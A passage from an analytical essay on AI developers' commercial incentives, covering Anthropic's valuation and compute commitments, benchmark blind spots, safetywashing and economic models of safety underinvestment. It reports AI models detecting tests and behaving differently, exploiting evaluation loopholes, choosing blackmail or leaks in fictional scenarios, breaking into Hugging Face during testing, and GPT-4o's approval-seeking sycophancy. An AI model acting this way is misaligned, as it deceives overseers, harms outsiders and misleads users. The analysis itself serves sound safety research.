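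Here F is free cash flow, r is the 12% return and g is the 3% growth rate. With $130 billion of free cash flow, the company would be worth $1,444 billion at the end of 2029. Discounting that by 12% a year for three and a half years gives about $970 billion in mid-2026. Rolfes estimates that to produce that much cash, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, or seven to nine times its run-rate of about $50 billion in June 2026.

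Most of the $965 billion valuation depended on future growth. In the note's pessimistic case, revenue reaches only $150 billion to $200 billion in 2030 and computing costs consume most of it. The company would then be worth $180 billion to $290 billion, at least 70% less. When growth slows, an investor has to lower the forecast for every later year, so the valuation falls by much more than one quarter's missing revenue.

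By November the multiple had fallen. Observer reports that the top of Anthropic's proposed price range valued it at about $1.02 trillion, which is 15 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Between May and November, its run-rate revenue rose by about $21 billion, but its valuation rose by only $55 billion. At May's multiple, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.39 trillion. Revenue had grown quickly, but investors in May had already expected a great deal of growth, and since then growth had slowed and AI prices had fallen.

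The rule of thumb is therefore a poor way to estimate how much one more sale adds to a developer's valuation. A developer can add billions in revenue and gain little value if it grows more slowly than investors expected, so it is under pressure to keep growing quickly, however large it already is.

### What PitchBook's rating rewards

PitchBook published its rating of Anthropic in June 2026, before the S-1 was public. Rolfes scored the company out of ten on five dimensions.

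| Dimension | Weight | Score | Main considerations |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | Run-rate per dollar of capital raised |
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | Share of business customers, and how much they go on spending |
| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | Security and cost of the supply of computing power |
| Governance | 20% | 8.0 | Legal structure, founder control and shareholder rights |
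| Durability of advantage | 20% | 9.0 | Lead in coding, and how hard it is for customers to leave |

The weighted average is 8.2. None of the five scores measures the safety of Anthropic's models or how much testing it does. Under governance, Rolfes discusses the company's legal duty to its mission and the trust that helps oversee it. These arrangements are meant to protect the mission from commercial pressure, but Rolfes treats them mainly as uncertainties that could delay the listing or affect shareholders' rights.

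On durability of advantage, Rolfes cites Claude's lead on SWE-bench Pro, a capability benchmark, but gives more weight to how deeply customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their work. Rolfes estimates that benchmark leads have a "six- to 12-month half-life," while switching costs last longer.

Suppose Anthropic had raised another $1 billion and spent all of it on hidden safety work. Its capital efficiency ($47 billion of run-rate revenue divided by $126.8 billion of capital) would have fallen from 0.371 to 0.368, and no other dimension of the rating would have risen. The penalty is tiny, so the rating gives a developer hardly any reason to cut safety work, but it doesn't reward doing more. If the work prevented an accident three years later, revenue quality might benefit, but nobody could tell that the work was the reason.

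One analyst's rating is limited evidence about investors in general. It doesn't track the prices investors paid, because xAI scored 5.0 and had a much higher multiple than Anthropic. Some of the inputs were also guesses. Rolfes estimated net revenue retention at 140% to 170%, and Anthropic later reported about 900%, perhaps on a different definition. If analysts had this much trouble estimating a number the company could count, they would find it far harder to judge hidden safety work from outside. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value Anthropic less because it has to balance their interests against its mission.

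### Computing power on fixed contracts

Anthropic spends much of its capital and revenue on computing power. By its November amendment, it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. A week later, the total was $900.9 billion. The payments extend to 2045, and nearly half are due before the end of 2030. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), about $214 billion of the total is under arrangements that Anthropic could end or that depend on unmet conditions. National Law Review notes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments that the total excludes because the contracts have no fixed dollar amount.

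Much of Anthropic's computing bill is fixed. It has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft under large cloud contracts "regardless of actual usage", according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi. It also expects to pay SpaceXAI, the owner of the rival Grok models, about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times. Most of Anthropic's own customers, however, pay only for what they use.

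This makes a slow quarter expensive. In an invented example, a developer expects $20 billion of revenue, $14 billion of computing costs and $4 billion of other costs, for a profit of $2 billion. Revenue comes in 10% lower, at $18 billion. The developer would still make a profit of $1.4 billion if its computing costs also fell by 10%, but with those costs fixed it makes none.

Anthropic's real figures leave a similarly thin margin. It has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for that year, it would total $67.8 billion, less than those payments even before salaries. If revenue grew by 20% every quarter, it would reach about $109 billion, and the payments would equal 65% of it. Some of the money may buy capacity that lasts beyond the year, so the payments are not the same as a year's costs. But Anthropic clearly expected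 fast growth when it signed these contracts.

Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough for about two years of payments at that rate. The share sale was also meant to raise roughly $85 billion.

Anthropic made a loss in the third quarter partly because it had too little computing capacity under long contracts and spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations also contributed, and without it the company would have made an operating profit. Although short-term computing is easy to give up, Anthropic is moving towards cheaper long contracts. These commit it for years, which makes it more dependent on growth.

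This raises the cost of delaying a release. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by about $7 billion a month. If an extra month of testing delayed that growth by a month, the company's annualised revenue would be about $7 billion lower than planned, and it would still owe about $6 billion on its commitments for the month. The actual cost would probably be lower, because customers would keep using existing models and Anthropic could use spare machines for research. A delay would hurt most if a competitor released a better model during that month.

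Some suppliers are also investors. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computing power to it and resell its models. If AI earned less than expected, they could lose money on all three, and they would have less to support Anthropic with when it needed help. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives.

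### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The S-1 lists 88 risks. Mint reports that the first is that Anthropic's models have behaved, and may again behave, in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". CBS News adds that Anthropic may be unable to insure itself properly, because the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote very little about the risks to everyone else. This is to be expected, since a prospectus is supposed to tell investors how they might lose money, but it makes the S-1 a poor source on harm to outsiders.

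Anthropic added in the November amendment that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". According to Rijo, that would trigger extra rules under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic may therefore have to do more safety work just as its computing bills rise.

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. thezvi reads the S-1 as a sign that Anthropic won't slow down alone, beyond accepting outside evaluators inside the company. He thinks Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and he notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. On that reading, Anthropic sees slowing down alone as a threat to its survival, which would give it a strong reason to keep up with less careful competitors.

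### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders are unusually free to ignore shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty allows directors to spend money on safety even when shareholders would rather keep it, but doesn't specify how much they should spend.

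The founders' controlling share is called Class F, and four of the seven co-founders can decide how to vote it on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Business partners such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

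The trust could choose directors who would support a costly delay. But thezvi argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. In practice, much depends on whether the founders are and remain willing to pay for hidden safety work.

According to Mint, a founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing before losing a say over the Class F share. A founder who had done so would personally lose little if a delayed release hurt the share price or if an accident destroyed the company's value. The arrangement therefore weakens a financial reason to hurry, but also one to be cautious.

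Voting control would keep public shareholders from forcing the founders to release a model early, but it would not keep customers from leaving or reduce what Anthropic owes under its computing contracts. If a long delay sent customers to OpenAI or Google, the founders would still have to pay Anthropic's suppliers, and they might have to ask investors for the money on worse terms.

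## Why a latent safety failure can leave scores and revenue unchanged

A safety defect that has not yet hurt anyone is much harder for customers to notice than a months-long delay to an Anthropic model. Such a defect can leave both benchmark scores and revenue unchanged for four reasons. Benchmarks average over ordinary tasks, while serious harm tends to come from rare ones. A model may behave differently when it detects a test. The harm may fall on people who are not customers, and it may come long after the customers have paid.

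### Rare failures in a test of ordinary tasks

If a model gets 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks right, it scores 90%. Perhaps 99 of its wrong answers were harmless mistakes and the other would have wiped a hospital's records. Fixing that one answer would raise the score by 0.1 percentage points, as much as fixing a wrong date. Luck in the choice of tasks typically moves a score like this by about one point, so nobody would notice the improvement from the score.

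Usually the disaster won't come up in the test at all. If a model fails severely in a fraction p of its uses, and a test has n tasks typical of those uses, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose developer A's model fails severely once in 1,000,000 uses and developer B's once in 100,000. A 1,000-task test has a 0.1% chance of finding a severe failure in A's model and a 1% chance of finding one in B's. About 99% of the time, the test finds no severe failure in either model, even though B's fails severely ten times as often.

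A longer test helps, but detecting rare failures takes a very large number of tasks. AA-Briefcase, the office-work test in Artificial Analysis' index, has 91. After n tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that completes 1,000 tasks without a severe failure could therefore still fail severely as often as once in about 333 uses. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 3 million.

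Many benchmark papers don't report how much of a difference between results could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks. Only 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Benchmarks can detect differences in frequent errors more easily than in rare ones. If one model fails 33% of 1,000 tasks and another fails 25%, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. Many errors are this common. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, which draws on the annual AI Index from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that AI agents fail roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the same index, reports that 26 leading models had hallucination rates (how often they made things up) from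 22% to 94% in one accuracy test.

Customers run into errors like these in their own trials, so both scores and revenue provide information about everyday reliability. Reliability is part of safety, because an agent that often misreads instructions will eventually delete the wrong file.

### What a billion uses a day can expose

Ordinary use tests a model far more times than any benchmark does. At a billion uses a day, A's model would fail severely about 1,000 times a day and B's about 10,000 times. Someone still has to recognise the failures and connect them, and 1,000 people in separate conversations might each think they had been unlucky. But even a one-in-a-million failure is unlikely to stay hidden for long in a popular product if it can happen to anyone on any day.

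What stays hidden is mainly failure that needs conditions not yet met. The overall rate is a product of two numbers:

$$p = P(\text{condition}) \times P(\text{failure given the condition})$$

A model might give a skilled microbiologist the missing step for a weapon every time the request came in a certain form. If nobody with the skill and the motive makes that request, a billion uses a day for a year will produce no such failures. A failure could also depend on a new method of attack, or on access to a tool that the model has never had. A year of safe use is good evidence only about the conditions that arose in that year.

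Testers can create a rare condition on purpose. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 uses and the model fails in 10% of those cases, the failure occurs about once in a million uses. A thousand ordinary tasks would almost certainly not reveal it, but a thousand tasks built around the situation would produce about 100 failures. Developer A spent its four months on this kind of testing, which depends on someone thinking of the situation in advance and on the model behaving in the test as it would in real use.

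### Models that detect a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators have to work out how a model that detects it is being observed would behave when it isn't.

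A model can behave better in training than in real work without planning to deceive anyone. Developers train it to behave well in artificial situations, which often share recognisable features, such as invented company names or a moral dilemma in the first message. The model may learn to behave well when it sees those features and behave less well in real work.

A larger test doesn't expose a failure that occurs only outside tests. A model that fails in 1% of real uses, but never when it detects a test, could complete a million test tasks without failing.

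Good results are therefore harder to interpret than bad ones. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. The 85% is plainly a bad sign, but we can't tell from the 1% alone whether o3-mini would behave well in a real company or was better at recognising fiction.

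### Harm to people who are not customers

An employer might use a model to sort job applications, and the model might mark down good candidates from one neighbourhood. The employer still gets a shortlist of capable people and saves money, so it renews the contract. The rejected applicants don't know why they failed, and they aren't customers who could cancel a subscription. The harm will not affect the developer's revenue unless somebody sues or a reporter investigates.

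A model can harm outsiders before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. In Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a smart, misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot protect itself by choosing a safer supplier, because it never bought the model that attacked it.

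### Harm that comes after the reward

Developers get rewarded quickly. Usage fees raise run-rate revenue within weeks, and a user can give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up seconds after reading it. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a medicine, that person may be delighted with the chatbot for weeks and renew the subscription before falling ill.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, shows how early approval can get a bad model through review. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at winning users' approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may look better without being better by exploiting quirks in the people who rate its answers.

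The more detailed of OpenAI's two accounts, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), first describes how the company trains an update. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

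OpenAI then reviewed the finished update. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the update with the existing version among a small number of users. Their ratings, preferred answers and usage suggested that they liked the update. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk and were researching emotional reliance.

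Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these subjective impressions against good test results and happy users. It launched the model because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

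OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the second account, on 2 May, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch review and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

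Besides failing to reveal the fault, user approval probably helped cause the sycophancy during training, and it then led OpenAI to release the update. The good offline results are also believable, because benchmark scores held steady in the experiment with warm-sounding models even though the models made more errors.

The sycophancy in OpenAI's update was a frequent fault in a product with 500 million weekly users, and it was noticed within days, so the episode is weak evidence of how long a rare failure could stay hidden. The evidence also comes from OpenAI's own accounts, which give no figures for the A/B test. Outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update, or whether they would have changed their minds after another month.

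### Whether safety benchmarks fill the gap

A developer could publish scores from tests designed to catch dangerous behaviour. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether such scores measure anything that capability scores don't. They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, and rescaled each benchmark so that all 12 had the same average and spread. Then they found the weighted combination on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. This gave each model i a capability score:

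$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

Here B is the model's rescaled result on benchmark j and w is that benchmark's weight. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated correlations below 40% as low. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

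| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
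| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capability. A developer could train a larger model, publish its better ETHICS score and call that progress on safety, which would be safetywashing in the study's sense. ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise what is right, but a model that can do this may still act badly.

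The choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a popular measure of forecasting error, gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, because it also penalises being wrong more often. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

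Ren and colleagues point out that if a test captures a real safety property and its scores correlate highly with capability, the property will probably improve as models do. A buyer who chose by capability would then get some safety as well. The negative correlations are more worrying, because in that sample the buyer of a more capable model was also more likely to get a sycophantic one.

Later results vary from one risk to another. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71, where lower is better). Both improved in generation 3.0, and the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, found that larger models were safer in all five model series it compared. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*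 (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that some safety properties improve with scale, some get worse, and many are flat or mixed.

Two studies compared safety with capability more directly. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its Arena rating. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top by votes but was among the models most prone to dangerous actions. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) rated newer models on human-rights scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than the weaker Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

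A safety score may rise more because a model has become competent than because it has become cautious. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that plan physical tasks. The share of tasks with a safe plan was almost exactly the share with a workable plan multiplied by a measure of safety awareness. Among 18 open-source models, planning improved with size, but safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57%. In a hypothetical example, if workable plans rise from 40% of tasks to 80% and half of them are safe each time, the share of tasks with a safe plan doubles from 20% to 40%. The share with a workable but dangerous plan, the kind that could hurt somebody, also doubles from 20% to 40%.

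A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues ran several agent benchmarks on the same 18 models. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. The small Llama 3.1 8B came first on it, with 0.89 out of 1. The same model came last on one measure from R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe, because it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. The two benchmarks measure different things, so they need not agree, but a developer could choose which result to advertise.

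R-Judge's headline score doesn't reliably show whether a model can tell safe records from unsafe ones. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time. It would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

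In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. This may be partly because safety covers several things, and the paper doesn't treat the disagreement as proof that the tests are bad. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their agreement better than whether they tested the same thing.

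In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, the weapons-knowledge test, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but refuses can therefore get the same score as one that couldn't explain it. The difference would appear only if somebody found a way past the refusals.

Most safety benchmarks are also too short to catch harm that builds up slowly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 143 of the benchmarks it reviewed, or 68%, relied on a single exchange with the model. Such a test could catch flattery in one answer but not the effects of months of flattery on a user.

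Safety benchmarks still provide some information that capability scores don't. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on the developer. They ran each model only once per benchmark and tested few models from each developer, so their study can't explain the differences. If developers published several safety results, a careful buyer could learn something by looking at them together.

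### How often developers publish safety results

Almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but Stanford HAI found that few do so for responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and factuality. Most entries in its table of these benchmarks are empty, according to AI News. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result for StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests.

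A developer with an empty entry may still have run safety tests. Developers describe many of their own safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany major releases. But if every developer uses different tests, a buyer can't compare the results as easily as capability scores. The buyer also has to trust the developers' results, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent testing does not always confirm them.

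Even a published result may measure the wrong thing. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was the only bias benchmark OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5, and the only one Anthropic reported when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Across 53 models, BBQ accuracy tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests.

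## How rewards for measured results could reduce hidden safety work

A developer loses little by publishing no results on jailbreak or bias tests, but a weak coding score can keep it off customers' shortlists. Economists have studied uneven rewards like this for decades, mostly in schools, factories and shops. They have modeled when rewarding one task draws effort away from another and when it doesn't.

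### Teachers, house builders and work that nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her pupils answers to statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

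In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer can measure some tasks imperfectly and others not at all. A bonus for a measured task makes the worker put more effort into it and less into everything else. For example, a factory worker paid per item may stop looking after the machine.

A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time but can't measure the builder's attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should pay a flat fee, with no bonus for punctuality, if a job done without attention to detail is worthless and if finishing on time and attending to detail draw on the same hours. The proof assumes that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee and will divide it between the two as the homeowner asks.

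Unlike the homeowner, no one in the market for AI can remove the reward for capability, because it comes from many decisions by customers who want a good model and investors who want a good return. Managers inside a developer have more control over what they reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, which supports having a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on release dates. But someone above both the safety and capability teams still divides up the computing power and picks the release date, and that person is fully exposed to the market's reward for capability.

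Owners have a reason to protect what nobody measures, because neglecting it can reduce the value of what they own. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while salaried managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant, but a franchisee who did so would lose part of its future value, so the chain can safely let franchisees chase sales. The owners of an AI developer resemble the franchisee, since a ruined reputation would make their shares worth less. How far this protects the public depends on how much of an accident's cost the shareholders would bear.

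### A developer with two tasks

A small model puts the market's reward and the developer's own interest in safety side by side. Suppose a developer chooses an amount of capability effort c and an amount of hidden safety effort s to maximise

$$bc + ds - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(c^2 + s^2 + 2kcs\right)$$

Here b is the market's reward for each unit of capability effort, and d is what the developer gains from each unit of safety effort, such as a lower risk of lawsuits or the satisfaction of founders who care about safety. The rest is the cost of the work, which rises faster than the effort because a developer uses its most suitable people and cheapest machines first. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how the two kinds of effort affect each other's cost. More of one kind makes the other more expensive if k is positive and less expensive if k is negative.

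The developer adds effort of each kind until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

$$b = c + ks \qquad\qquad d = s + kc$$

Solving the two equations together gives

$$c = \frac{b - kd}{1-k^2} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{d - kb}{1-k^2}$$

The table shows what happens when the market's reward doubles and the developer's own gain from safety stays at 1.

| k | Market's reward b | Capability effort c | Hidden safety effort s |
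|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

With k at 0.5, doubling the reward for capability reduces safety work to zero. The developer cares about accidents as much as before, but it now puts so much effort into capability that the burden of even the first bit of safety work would equal its value to the company. With k at −0.5, the same doubling raises safety effort by a third.

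A larger market reward therefore reduces safety effort only if k is positive, and only slightly if k is small. If k is 0.1, doubling the reward lowers safety effort from 0.91 to 0.81. To keep safety effort steady, the developer's own gain from safety has to rise by k times the increase in the market's reward. If k is 0.5 and the reward doubles from 1 to 2, that gain has to rise from 1 to 1.5.

A fall in safety effort is not automatically underinvestment. Let B and D be what the two kinds of effort are worth to everyone, including the developer. The best amount of safety effort is then

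$$s^* = \frac{D - kB}{1-k^2}$$

If models have become twice as useful to the world, B has doubled too, and if k is positive, it is right for developers to do somewhat less safety work. They underinvest in safety only if b is higher than B or d is lower than D. When developers compete for rank, b is quite likely to be higher than B. A developer that overtakes a rival by one point on an index may win many of the rival's customers, although the world has gained only a slightly better model.

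The same algebra gives the amount a single employer would pay for capability if it wanted both kinds of effort and could measure capability perfectly. That amount is B − k(D − d), a simple case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. With B at 2, D at 3, d at 1 and k at 0.5, the employer would pay 1, half of what the capability is worth. Safety effort would then rise from 0 to 0.67. But the best amount for everyone is 2.67, so cutting the reward for capability would close only a quarter of the gap. Most of the shortfall in this example comes from the developer's own gain being too low, which wouldn't change if investors gave less weight to benchmarks.

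### What decides whether the two efforts compete

Capability work and safety work need many of the same engineers and machines. A cluster of chips can't train the next model while it is running attacks on a finished one. A rich developer can partly solve this by hiring more engineers and renting more chips, so the tightest constraint is probably time before a release. Four months of testing shortens the model's lead over its rivals by four months, however much money the company has. Safeguards can also make a model less useful after release, when they cause it to refuse harmless requests along with dangerous ones.

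Other work lowers k. A developer that trains models to use a computer has to build sealed environments for them to practise in, and testers can use the same environments to look for dangerous behaviour. Researchers who find out why a model deceives people in a test may also learn why it makes ordinary mistakes. A more capable model can help write the attacks that testers try on it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* uses hallucinations, or invented facts, to show where commercial and safety interests diverge. Unreliable answers discourage banks from using language models in their core business, so a developer that solved the problem would have a large advantage, and developers undoubtedly spend a lot on it. The same reasoning applies to any frequent accident that costs customers money, but not to rare catastrophes, because preventing them brings no reliable advantage over competitors.

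The model above has no budget limit, but a company close to bankruptcy may skimp on safety because it can't pay for it, in which case more revenue could improve its testing. According to the same article, empirical studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins. It also describes a theoretical model by Evans and Gilpatric in which owners take less care than is best for everyone if they mainly fear bankruptcy from poor sales, but may take more if they mainly fear a ruinous lawsuit.

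According to the 2025 article, many AI startups feared falling behind more than they feared a rare disaster. Anthropic's large cash reserve should ease the fear of falling behind, but its fixed computing contracts add to it.

### Losses larger than the company

The developer's own gain from safety can be too low because a company can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that cannot pay in full for harm for which a court holds them liable. If an accident would cost others H and the injurer has assets of A, the injurer's loss is

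$$L = \min(A, H)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is worth $100 billion and its model could cause $500 billion of damage. Lowering the chance of that accident by one percentage point is worth $5 billion to everyone but only $1 billion to the owners. In Shavell's model, under a rule that makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, they take too little care whenever their assets are less than the harm. Shavell (2005) adds that they will also do the risky activity too often. For a developer, that could mean releasing models it would have held back if it had to pay for all the damage. The injurers in Shavell's later model are individuals, and he expects many, but not all, of the conclusions to hold for firms.

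The cap also distorts the choice among precautions. A developer could make an accident less likely, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or make it less damaging, by building a way to shut down every copy of a model within minutes. In the example above, preparations that cut the damage from $500 billion to $150 billion would save the public $350 billion if the accident happened, but would save the owners nothing, since $150 billion would still bankrupt the developer. We should therefore expect developers to neglect emergency preparations more than prevention.

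In one exception, limited assets lead to too much care. If an accident bankrupts a company, the money it spent on prevention would have gone to the victims anyway. A $1 billion precaution that leaves a 10% chance of bankruptcy therefore costs the owners only $900 million in expectation. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution*, show that this discount can produce excessive care only with precautions that make accidents less likely, not with those that make accidents smaller. The discount hardly matters for rare disasters, since with a 1% chance of bankruptcy the same precaution costs the owners $990 million.

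It's debatable how many frontier developers are near the cap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay it, but many of the startups of 2025 probably could not. The article still concludes that other distortions matter more. Its author's gut feeling is that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

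Some of these startups have become much richer since. Anthropic now has enough cash and credit to pay a $20 billion judgment several times over, and its owners also stand to lose the future profits behind most of its valuation. Growth has given the owners more reason to avoid a ruinous accident, at least one that people would trace to Anthropic. The cap still matters when damage runs into the trillions, and for smaller developers with less to lose.

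### Benefits that go to competitors

Some of the value of safety work goes to other developers, who don't pay for it. Suppose a new method for detecting deceptive models costs $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million. The method is worth $200 million to the industry, but a company that develops it loses $60 million, whether it publishes the details or keeps them secret.

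Splitting the market among more companies worsens the shortfall in research. Research costs about the same whether a developer has a million customers or a hundred million, so each company gets less from it as its share shrinks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* predicts the largest shortfall in exploratory research, such as work on AI systems with formal safety guarantees. The shortfall is smaller for incremental improvements to existing training methods because they soon improve the developer's own product.

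### Travel agencies and their model supplier

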